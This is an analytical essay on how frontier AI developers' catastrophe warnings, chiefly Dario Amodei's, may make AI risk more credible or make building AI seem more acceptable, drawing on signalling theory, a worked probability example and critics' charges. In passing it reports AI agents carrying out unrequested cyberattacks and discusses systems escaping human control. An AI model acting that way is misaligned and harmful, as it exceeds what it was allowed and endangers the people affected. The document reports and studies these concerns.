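# How an AI developer's warnings affect public and elite beliefs about AI risk

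## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk, and the two effects in dispute

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems also warn that such systems could cause a catastrophe. Their chief executives have said so in essays, interviews, a signed statement about human extinction and testimony to the United States Senate. Companies rarely talk about their own products this way, and people disagree about the effect. The warnings may make the danger easier to believe, since the speakers know the technology well and seem to have something to lose by frightening the public. The warnings may also make people more willing to accept that companies build such systems. A company that warns of the danger can seem responsible, and a reader who hears that powerful AI is coming may conclude that nobody can stop it.

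A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, and Anthropic (which makes Claude). Anthropic is the clearest case for studying warnings because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, issues them most often and at greatest length. He and his sister Daniela left OpenAI in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*).

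Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, a lasting loss of human control, or human extinction. AI executives who warn about it also warn about job losses and disinformation, often in the same document, so someone who tells a pollster that AI is risky may have any of these in mind. Elites are people whose beliefs have unusual influence on decisions, such as legislators, officials, AI researchers, executives and investors. They should be considered separately from the general public because Amodei wrote several of his warnings chiefly for them.

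### The main warnings, 2023 to 2026

- May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. His worst fear was that the technology industry would "cause significant harm to the world", a remark that appears in Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI* (2023). When Senator Josh Hawley asked about language models that might manipulate undecided voters, Altman said he was nervous about it, CBS News (2023) reported. His opening statement, which Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, reproduces, was milder. Altman told the senators that the benefits of the tools already released "vastly outweigh the risks", and he suggested licensing and testing for models above some threshold of capability. He did not mention extinction in it.

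- May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a single sentence to the effect that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should rank as a global priority beside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did many academic researchers, Bill Gates, and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. The sentence has no particular audience and no remedy attached, which probably made it easier to sign.

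- July 2023. Amodei testified to the same Senate subcommittee, warned that AI might within a few years help many more people to carry out biological attacks, and asked for regulation. He has described the risks as a sequence, which Fortune (2025) summarises: bias and misinformation at present, then dangerous scientific and engineering knowledge, and finally systems too autonomous for people to control.

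- October 2024. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, wrote for a general reader about what could go right. His central guess was that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five or ten. He thought most people underestimated the benefits as badly as they underestimated the risks.

- January 2026. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned to the dangers. He asks the reader to play national security adviser to a state that has just learned of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", 50 million minds, each far more capable than any Nobel laureate. The adviser should worry, he writes, about the aims of the geniuses themselves, about terrorists who might use them, about a government or company that might seize power with them, about mass unemployment and concentrated wealth, and about the side effects of very fast change. Amodei gave the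 38-page text to reporters in advance, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) presented it as a warning to the world. He hoped to reach citizens and companies, but his sharpest complaint was about US policymakers, some of whom, he wrote, deny that AI carries any risk.

- June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, addressed American lawmakers directly and asked for binding rules. Outside testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. His comparison was with the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

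- September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked other developers and governments to slow the rate at which models improve. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed independent evaluators inside every frontier developer, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators at once.

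- November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for legislators to consider. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, and it would set speed limits on AI that improves itself.

Amodei's demands grew over these three years. In January 2026 he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable" and allowed only for slight moderation. By September he wanted a slowdown. Throughout, he held that AI development should continue. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting the training of models, and in November he still called a stop or a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

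### Two effects, and what people would have believed anyway

Someone who reads one of these essays may change her beliefs about AI catastrophe, coming to think it more likely or expecting it to be worse. She may also rank AI higher among the problems that matter, which is a change in salience. Belief can change without salience changing. For example, a person can put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten and still vote based on food prices. The reader may also come to support new rules, or change her mind about whether companies should be building such systems at all, or whether anyone could prevent it.

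Amodei seems well aware that people can believe AI is risky without giving the issue much attention. He wrote in January 2026 that the public already worries a great deal about AI, but that the worry had not yet produced changes in policy. He wanted to raise the issue's salience more than to change readers' beliefs, and asked for their attention "in comparison to the thousands of other issues that dominate the news every day".

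A developer's warning has a credibility effect if it makes people think catastrophic risk is more likely or more serious. It has a normalisation effect if it makes them think building the systems in question is more acceptable or inevitable. These are different beliefs, so one warning can have both effects on the same reader, though commentators tend to argue for only one. In September 2026, for example, Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, and that declining to build it either deprives humanity of the benefits or "places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A reader who accepts all of that will be more afraid of AI and also more willing to see Anthropic build it. That willingness would be an intended effect of the warning, since Amodei argued for it openly.

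A poll that asks only about support for rules cannot show which effect has occurred. In aviation, which Amodei compares to AI, people who want strict inspection of aircraft have generally accepted that aircraft will fly. Support for testing AI models could likewise rise because people have become more accepting of AI, more afraid of it, or both.

Both effects are claims about causes, so both depend on a counterfactual: what people would have believed had the developer not spoken. Plenty else happened between 2023 and 2026. Hundreds of millions of people began to use chatbots, academics with no product to sell gave warnings of their own, and AI agents misbehaved in public. Someone whose fears grew in September 2026 might have reacted to Amodei's essay, or to the incident that helped to prompt it, or to neither. (Amodei makes a counterfactual claim of a different kind in the November essay,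 where he describes Anthropic's founding idea as making the overall risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. That concerns the danger itself. It could be true even if nobody ever listened to him.)

Amodei's statements suggest that he thinks the credibility effect on the public is small. In June 2026 he wrote that people worry about AI "because they correctly perceive that its risks are real", and he rejected the view that the industry needs better marketing. Two months later he argued on X that neither he nor other chief executives had turned the public against AI by discussing its risks. He thought the cause was that the industry had not yet delivered enough of the benefits it had promised. These statements are in some tension with an essay he wrote "to jolt people awake". They are consistent with it if he believed that the public already recognized the risks and only policymakers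 did not, which is roughly what he says in a footnote to that essay. He also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since colleagues in the industry blame talk like his for its bad reputation.

Gioino argues the opposite, that a company that keeps linking itself to safety reminds people of danger and makes them suspicious of the whole industry. She compares this to airlines, which by the 1930s kept mountains, night flights and maintenance work out of their advertisements because any of these might make people think of a crash. She grants that Anthropic's warnings reassured engineers, safety researchers, corporate customers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence. The same warnings may therefore calm some audiences and alarm others, a difference that an average across everyone would hide. Her evidence is an analogy, though, and a loose one, because airline advertisements were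 meant to sell tickets, whereas Amodei's essays call for legislation.

### Amodei on how to talk about risk

Amodei has discussed tone more openly than most executives, and his views bear on both effects. In 2024 he gave several reasons for talking mostly about risk. He thought a company that dwells on the benefits of its products sounds like a propagandist. He disliked how grandiosely some AI leaders speak of leading humanity to salvation, and he wanted to avoid science fiction. He also argued that market forces will bring most of the benefits whatever anyone says, while the size of the risks depends on what people do. He based this argument for warning people on the premise that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable".

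He objects strongly to the word "doomer". In the same essay, he wrote that he does not think AI will turn out mostly bad, and that he concentrates on risks because they are the only obstacle to a good future. On a podcast in July 2025, he said the label makes him "very angry" and denied that he was trying to control the industry, according to Fortune (2025).

The January 2026 essay has his fullest account. Its first rule for discussing risk is to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more broadly, a quasi-religious way of thinking about the subject. He also disagrees with the pessimists on substance. He regards AI systems with dangerous aims as a real possibility, but doesn't think theoretical arguments alone show that they are inevitable or even probable. When worry peaked in 2023 and 2024, he writes, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top",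 often through sensational social media accounts. They used the language of religion and science fiction and demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. By his account, a backlash followed, the issue became polarised, and by 2025 and 2026 enthusiasm for AI's opportunities was driving many political decisions.

If this is right, the way a warning is delivered can undo its credibility effect, at least among people in power. But Amodei presents it as an impression, and his essay contains a competing explanation. Near the end, he writes that trillions of dollars a year are at stake, and that so much money makes even the simplest restraints hard to impose. Politicians might have lost interest in AI risk for that reason even if everyone had spoken soberly.

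In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei, by placing himself between two extremes, narrows the range of actions people will consider and rebukes those who speak plainly. Mowshowitz wants stronger warnings, and his objection is a version of the normalisation charge. Quartz read Amodei's essay partly as positioning, with a billionaire begging society to restrain a technology his own company is racing to build and presenting that company as the only one voicing concern publicly.

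Amodei used stronger language in September 2026, when he said in an interview that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, a quote CBS News used as its headline (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* (2026), he added that the risks are real, that nobody needs to panic today or switch everything off, and that safeguards must keep up with the technology. In January he had blamed alarmists for overstating the risks, and now he blamed companies for understating them. Both criticisms can be fair, since they concern different people. But if companies were misleading the public, some of the people he found off-putting in 2023 were trying to correct the record.

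### Executives who play the risk down

The public record does not fit well with critics' frequent claim that the AI industry as a whole promotes fear of its products to make them seem powerful or to win favourable rules. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, a developer of large AI models, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical". In April 2024 he said that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the following year came near to posing existential risks. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Elon Musk to a meeting in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, and worried that lawmakers would get the wrong idea about companies like his. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further and holds, as Amodei understands him, that a system people train to follow instructions has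 no source for a dangerous impulse.

Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, but its leaders have expressed less concern about catastrophic risk than Amodei. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and in December 2023 he said that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Andy Jassy, who succeeded him as chief executive, praised AI's benefits in his April 2024 letter to shareholders and did not mention extinction.

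Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use to train large models, has been the most dismissive. He told the *New Yorker* in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". In September 2026 he put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and suggested that the AI leaders who predict one must have "ulterior reasons" (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). The same week he called the fears a "distraction" without a basis in science (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

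People who follow the news hear rich and well-informed people contradict one another about AI risk, with reassurance coming from companies at least as large as those issuing warnings. This disagreement does not settle whether the executives who warn are sincere. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone and would lose from almost any slowdown, while a leading developer might benefit from rules that its smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

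The same person's statements can also change over time. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he did not think everyone was going to go extinct, and in a September 2024 essay on AI's future the only harm he specified was disruption to the labour market. Two years later, he publicly backed Amodei's call for a slower pace.

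## Why a warning from the builder might persuade, and why it might reassure

Most people who hear Amodei warn of a catastrophe and Huang dismiss it cannot check either claim, because they have never seen inside a frontier developer. But they can ask what the speaker knows, what he stands to gain, and whether he acts as if he believes what he says. A developer who issues a warning clearly knows the technology. His interests and conduct are harder to judge, and how far the warning persuades or reassures listeners depends on how they judge both.

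### Why people might believe the builder

Listeners usually discount a company's claims about its own products, because the company profits from praise. That reason for doubt doesn't apply to a statement against the company's interest. American courts use similar reasoning. Under the federal rules of evidence, they generally exclude second-hand statements, but in some circumstances they admit one so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have said it only if he believed it. A chief executive's warning that his industry's products could kill people seems to be this kind of statement.

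It is not always clear whose interest a statement harms, though. When Amodei told CBS News that the industry had lied about the risks for too long, he criticised a group that includes Anthropic. But he has warned more than his rivals, so the remark probably hurt them more than him. The effect also depends on the audience, since a claim that a model can carry out cyberattacks may frighten a voter but impress a buyer of security software.

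Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), showed that such a message can still inform a listener, but only to the extent that the two parties want similar things. An essay about AI risk is close to cheap talk, because it may embarrass its author later but does not oblige him to give anything up.

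A costly signal is harder to send insincerely. A brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defines costly signals as statements or actions that would bring the sender a political, reputational or monetary loss if he backed down. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, for example to test its models. It sinks costs when it pays at the outset, as with a new testing facility. It takes on instalment costs when it commits to costs that come later, as with continued verification of its systems. Some costs are reducible, which means the company pays up front but may recover the money, as with research that makes models easier to interpret. Anthropic delayed its first Claude model until another company had released something similar, and the brief treats that delay as an instalment cost. Amodei's pledge in September 2026 to admit outside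 evaluators ties Anthropic's hands and also brings continuing costs.

Anthropic sent a more expensive signal in April 2026. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication, recounts that the company published a 244-page document about a model called Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release the model to the public. Anthropic judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous and gave access only to selected technology partners so that defenders could prepare. It presumably gave up a good deal of revenue, but the document also publicized the most capable model it had built, so the net cost is hard to estimate.

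*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) offers a useful test for such cases, fakeability, which is how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it stands for. Anyone can write a worried essay. A company could also pretend that a mediocre model was too dangerous to sell, but not for long if outside partners were using it. The paper also notes that a signal's meaning can shift as incentives change. If warnings win praise, companies that do not mean them will start to issue them, and listeners will learn less from each one.

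Few members of the public will weigh any of this directly. Most will hear about it from politicians, journalists and experts. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) is the standard account of how such messages shape public opinion. Zaller argued that people receive only some of the messages in circulation, and that those who follow public affairs receive more. People tend to reject a message that conflicts with their loyalties, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. When polled, they answer from whatever comes to mind. Attentive people therefore move towards the shared view when elites agree, and follow their own side when elites split.

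Rival executives and prominent academics signed the 2023 statement on extinction, which made it fairly close to a united cue. The cue was divided when Amodei and Huang argued publicly in September 2026. Zaller's theory would predict that a divided cue polarizes attentive listeners and may leave average opinion unchanged. But he was writing about politics, where people can use party labels to identify their side, and it isn't obvious that most people have a side in an argument between a chip manufacturer and an AI developer.

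The warning people hear may also differ from the one the developer gave. In June 2026 Anthropic published a post called "When AI builds itself", and news outlets around the world reported that the company was urging a global pause. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* (2026) points out that the post only said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing. People who saw the headlines therefore got a stronger warning than Anthropic had issued, without the qualifications that might have reassured them.

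### Why a warning might make building more acceptable

Listeners can take reassurance from the fact that AI developers keep building the technology they warn about. They can reason that the people who know it best would stop if it were really that dangerous, so it probably isn't. A nervous airline passenger reasons in the same way when she relaxes during turbulence because the cabin crew are still serving coffee. If listeners reason this way, a product launch in the same month as a warning partly offsets the warning's effect.

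The same observation can also lead to a different conclusion. In September 2026 Amodei said he agreed with Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned publicly that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, replied that if Amodei truly agreed he would halt his most advanced research, especially on AI that builds its own successors. She still feared the danger but lost confidence in Amodei. She argued that stopping is possible, since leading biologists called a voluntary moratorium on some gene-splicing experiments in 1974, and Anthropic could still be very valuable if it concentrated on helping businesses use its existing models.

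Developers who warn about AI while building it say that stopping would achieve nothing because others would continue. Amodei argued in January 2026 that the recipe for powerful AI is extremely simple, and that if democratic countries stopped, authoritarian ones would carry on. Some people who worry more than he does think that two governments could verify and enforce an agreement to slow down, if they wanted one. A listener who accepts Amodei's argument can believe the danger is real and still trust the speaker, and may also conclude that opposing the technology is pointless.

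This second conclusion can spread without a warning. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often described the technology as unavoidable. William Dally of Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal, referring to experts who wanted a pause, said "I don't think it's going to happen." The study suggests that believing AI is inevitable makes a legislator's job easier, because legislators don't have to solve a problem that nobody could have prevented. Dally spoke for Huang's company and was hardly giving a warning, so if people accept AI as inevitable, reassuring executives may deserve as much of the blame as alarming ones. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, two critics of the industry, told KQED, a California public broadcaster, that AI's boosters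 and its "doomers" are two sides of the same coin, and that people should question the claim that AI is inevitable.

A developer who sounds careful may also make AI development as a whole seem more morally acceptable. People who would object to a reckless company building such systems may feel differently about a worried one. Amodei's description of Anthropic encourages this response. He wrote that the company has sought a "middle way" between abstaining and rushing, in which AI companies compete on safety. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes a pattern in which the founders of OpenAI, and then of Anthropic, feared what unrestrained companies would do with AI and said that their own laboratory could be trusted to do better. By this account, market incentives then turned each laboratory into the kind of corporation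 its founders had feared.

A warning can also suggest how much alarm is reasonable. Amodei wrote in a January essay that rules should impose no more burden than necessary, and that much stronger action would require stronger evidence of imminent danger. Mowshowitz read the essay's central message as saying that AI might kill everyone, but that one should not ask for anything too burdensome. That paraphrase is harsh, since Amodei also said that stronger action might well become necessary. Still, a reader could plausibly end up both more worried and more content with modest measures.

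### A worked example

A probability calculation with invented numbers shows how a developer's warning and its continued building might together affect a listener's beliefs. Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk from AI is high. She thinks a developer would issue a warning with 80% probability if the risk is high and 40% if it is not. She also thinks the developer would keep building with 50% probability if the risk is high and 95% if it is not.

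In 1,000 worlds that match her beliefs, the risk is high in 200 and not high in 800, so her starting estimate is 20%. Developers warn in 160 of the high-risk worlds and 320 of the others. If she knows only that the developer has warned, her estimate rises to 160 out of 480, or 33%. Developers build in 100 of the high-risk worlds and 760 of the others, so if she knows only that the developer is building, her estimate falls to about 12%. Developers do both in 80 of the high-risk worlds and 304 of the others, so if she knows both, her estimate is about 21%.

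| What the listener takes into account | Her estimate that the risk is high |
|---|---|
| Neither the warning nor the building | 20% |
| The warning alone | 33% |
| The building alone | 12% |
| Both | 21% |
| Both, but she thinks a race forces everyone to build | 33% |
| Both, but she thinks warnings are marketing | 12% |

The last two rows change one assumption each. If she believes that competition forces every developer to build regardless of the danger, then building is equally likely in both kinds of world, so only the warning affects her estimate, and she ends at 33%. If she believes that developers warn in order to sell, then warnings are equally likely in both kinds of world, so only the building affects her estimate, and she ends at 12%. Two people who hear the same speech can therefore rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf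 (2026) made a similar observation about the reception of Amodei's September essay. He wrote that those who think of Amodei as the good AI executive will find responsible leadership in it, and those who think he is a huckster will find more of the same.

The table shows that the warning raised her estimate by about nine points. She would have known about the building anyway, and without any news of a warning, that knowledge would have lowered her estimate from 20% to 12%. With the warning, it ends at 21%. If she had noticed that the developer was building and had pointedly said nothing about danger, her estimate would have fallen further, to about 4%. A survey taken before she had heard of either the company or its warning, and repeated afterwards, would show only the rise from 20% to 21%.

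The calculation assumes that the two signals are independent given the truth, meaning that if she knew whether the risk was high, learning that a company was building would tell her nothing more about whether it would warn. This is doubtful, because companies that build may warn in order to look responsible. If 70% of the developers that build also warn when the risk is not high, instead of 40%, her estimate after both signals drops to 13%. On the statement-against-interest argument, builders have so much to lose from frightening people that few would warn without good reason. If only 20% of them would warn when the risk is not high, instead of 40%, her estimate rises to 34%.

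The model covers only the listener's belief in the risk. It has no term for whether she thinks companies should be building AI or whether anyone could stop them, so it cannot show a normalisation effect. It does help explain why the two effects might occur together. Her estimate stays at 33% because she believes a race forces everyone to build, which is very close to believing that AI is inevitable. A developer who wants listeners to believe his warning while he continues to build has good reason to persuade them that such a race exists.

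### The charge that warnings are advertising

Critics have long suspected that frightening claims about AI also flatter the people who build it. *The AI Con* (2025), by Bender, a linguist, and Hanna, a sociologist, begins with a Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone present for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates fantasy. They argue that this talk makes the people who build the technology look powerful, "if not godlike", and draws attention away from people whom automated systems have already harmed, such as Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after facial recognition software misidentified them.

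Lee Vinsel, who studies science and technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts but presents them as horrors. He aimed the term mainly at critics, not companies. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects it to the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that the more people fear Meta can control minds through advertising, the better its advertising looks to investors. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea to AI.

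Scott Alexander's blog post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes the writer Brian Chau's argument that warnings can work as self-promotion. In Chau's account, people ignore OpenAI when it calls itself exciting and innovative because they hear self-promotion. Saying that it is dangerous and that its products might take over the world conveys the same message but sounds self-deprecating. A warning would then only appear to go against the company's interest.

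Alexander (2026) has since argued, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that all of these accusations are false. He points first to experts with no company to promote. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. People have also given up money to warn others. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Alexander also notes that Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

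He also shows that Amodei's concern predates his commercial interest. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he did not work in technology, Amodei had a long recorded discussion about the dangers of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about them. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between companies and hoped they could learn to cooperate. His September 2026 proposal is much the same idea.

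This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says. It is weaker evidence about the warning's effect, because a sincere warning can still help sell a product. Bender and Hanna accept that some sellers believe their own marketing, but say what matters is that they can sell the product that way. Quartz made a similar complaint about the timing of Amodei's January 2026 essay, noting that Anthropic updated Claude the day he published it. But AI companies update their products so often that the timing means little.

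Even a sincere warning may be weak evidence that the danger has grown. In the worked example, someone who has feared superintelligence since 2013 might issue warnings in 2026 whether or not it had. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) makes roughly this objection. Sharp thinks the leaders of AI companies are sincere and wrong. He recalls that in 2019 Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI considered a language model called GPT-2 too dangerous to release (the company published the full version later that year). Sharp attributes such episodes to confirmation bias and describes the people at the frontier as zealots who are sometimes right. He therefore wants the public to treat them as activists rather than scientific authorities.

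The best answer to Sharp is that Amodei's warnings have changed with events, so listeners can learn more from them than from a warning that never changes. He wrote in a September 2026 essay that a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind about a pause after the events of summer 2026 that prompted the essay.

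*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms into causal steps and casts doubt on several of them. It argues that technology executives probably dominate policy discussions because they were already rich and powerful, not because of talk about extinction. It also suggests that talk of larger risks may strengthen the case for regulating AI now.

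The charge that warnings are advertising can be tested. If it is right, people who read a warning should rate the company's products as more capable and be more eager to buy or invest, and warnings should cluster around launches and funding rounds. Companies should also prefer to warn about dangers that imply a powerful product, such as a chatbot that might design a virus, rather than ordinary failures, such as wrong answers about tax. The charge is much weaker if customers pull back after a warning, or if companies keep warning when they have nothing to sell.

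### The charge that warnings seek favourable rules

A company might also want the public to be frightened because fear leads governments to regulate, and regulation can protect large firms from small ones. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit, which is known as regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, a few firms with most of the resources, and regulators who know less than the companies they regulate. All three hold for AI. A September 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic Armageddon*, applied the argument to Amodei and predicted that the rules he wants would entrench Anthropic and weaken its competitors.

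Capture does not require bad faith. The economist Bruce Yandle compared it to the alliance between Baptists, who supported bans on selling alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who supported them because they were good for business. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, explains that a company may share its allies' moral concern and still end up with rules whose costs fall hardest on smaller firms. So Alexander's evidence of sincerity is a good answer to the crude accusation, but it does not rule out capture.

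Better evidence comes from what companies say when they try to influence regulation. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies capture policy, and found three justifications more often than any others: that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires light regulation. Fear of catastrophe is not among them. This suggests that the industry mostly gets its way by resisting rules, and that Amodei's requests for them are unusual. But he also appeals to the national interest when he argues that holding back would hand AI to authoritarian states.

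The events of mid-2026 also fit badly with the idea that Anthropic's warnings were a successful plot to capture its regulators. Anthropic had lobbied for months to restrict exports of Nvidia's chips. The government then placed export controls on Anthropic's own frontier models and later extended them to OpenAI's, according to Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic’s ‘destroy the world’ doomerism backfired on America*, which concluded that Amodei had cast himself as the boy who cried wolf. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a broader turn towards improvised government control. An executive order in June asked companies to submit models for 30 days of voluntary testing before release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days after lobbying. If Anthropic's warnings helped to bring this about, they hurt Anthropic. But companies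 can try to capture a regulator and fail, so the bad result does not show what Anthropic intended.

A company's position on particular bills is probably the best evidence of whether it wants regulatory capture. A company that did would support requirements it already meets and oppose those that would cost it more than they cost its rivals. Karpf thinks Anthropic does this, since it asks the government to impose testing and auditing practices that it has already adopted. Its June proposal to test only the largest models is some evidence against this view, because it would spare small firms and burden Anthropic. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic supported a rule that it did not already follow and that its competitors could meet more cheaply.

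### The comparison with an oil company

In February 2023 OpenAI published a statement about how it would handle artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities. Scott Alexander responded in Astral Codex Ten with an analogy. Suppose ExxonMobil declared that preventing climate change was its core value, that it had consulted the leading environmentalists, and that it would do everything they wanted once climate change became a real threat. An environmentalist might feel grateful, but then wonder when that would be, why the company planned to keep pumping oil until then, and whether it would always wait for one more piece of proof because of its profits.

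Alexander conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because each extra half degree of warming does harm, whereas AI may do little damage until it passes some threshold. A developer therefore has a better excuse for waiting. But he argued that developing even harmless chatbots leaves researchers less time to learn how to control superintelligence. Forecasters on Metaculus had expected superintelligence around 2043, and after OpenAI's advances they expected it in 2031, which left researchers eight years instead of twenty.

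In its defence, OpenAI argued that releasing weaker systems gradually lets society adapt. Alexander replied that a company which believed this would wait until people had adjusted to one system before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

He also tried to reconstruct the better reasons a worried developer might have for continuing to build. One is that the careful companies have a lead and should keep it until just before dangerous systems arrive, when slowing down would teach researchers the most. He was sceptical, partly because no lead had lasted. Several competitors had comparable models within a few months of OpenAI's breakthroughs. But if the listener in the worked example finds this reasoning convincing, she will see a company that builds and warns as consistent,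 and will have less reason to treat the building as evidence of safety.

The analogy implies that developers will keep postponing the moment for caution. Amodei's statements fitted that prediction for a while. But in September 2026 he called for a slowdown and Altman agreed, which an ExxonMobil of the kind Alexander imagined would never have done. Anthropic's later delay of a training run might be a costly signal of the same change. In 2023 Alexander had asked for a firmer commitment, such as a plan specifying in advance which events would trigger which actions. An oil company could similarly make a legally binding promise to change course when warming reached 1.5 degrees. The comparison would be unfair to developers that set such triggers and followed them at a loss, though it would look generous to any that moved the triggers whenever they were about to be met.

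### Karpf's case for taking power from the speaker

Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, starts by accepting most of the case made by Amodei's defenders. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and believes what he says, and he agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he concludes that people should take the warning just seriously enough to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

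Karpf bases his argument on Anthropic's incentives. The company is winning the race that Amodei complains about, and is preparing to sell its shares to the public. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf writes. Karpf argues that this pressure compromises good intentions in predictable ways, so Amodei's proposals will last only until they get in Anthropic's way. Karpf's main example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. Karpf argues that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff, do similar work and earn perhaps a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf thinks the better comparison is with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

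Karpf overstates Amodei's belief in self-regulation. Amodei's June proposal was for binding rules, and the September essay called on governments to require other companies to accept evaluators. Karpf's argument that industry should not design the rules that govern it, even if its leaders mean well, is stronger. He wants governments to constrain the whole industry, so his position avoids an objection that defenders of Anthropic could raise against measures aimed at Anthropic alone, which is that weakening the most worried developer would leave the field to the others. Karpf himself says he cannot credit Altman or Elon Musk with the same sincerity as Amodei. He also denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable, which removes the usual reason for accepting a careful builder as the best available.

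Karpf's argument shows that a person can find a warning completely credible and become less willing to let the speaker build. If most people reasoned as he does, those who considered Amodei sincere would be the most eager to take decisions about AI away from companies. If they were instead the most willing to leave those decisions to Anthropic, that would suggest that his warnings provide moral cover. The prediction about evaluators has to be tested separately, by checking whether they publish findings that embarrass Anthropic and whether they keep their access afterwards.

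## Experiments that show people a warning

Researchers can test whether a warning changes beliefs by showing it to some people and not to others. If they choose at random who sees it, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so the beliefs of those who didn't see the warning show what the others would have believed without it. Most of these experiments use warnings about AI in general rather than a developer's own words. They can still show whether a frightening message has a credibility effect, which the theory assumes.

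### Headlines about extinction

The largest test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), in which Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They preregistered all three experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

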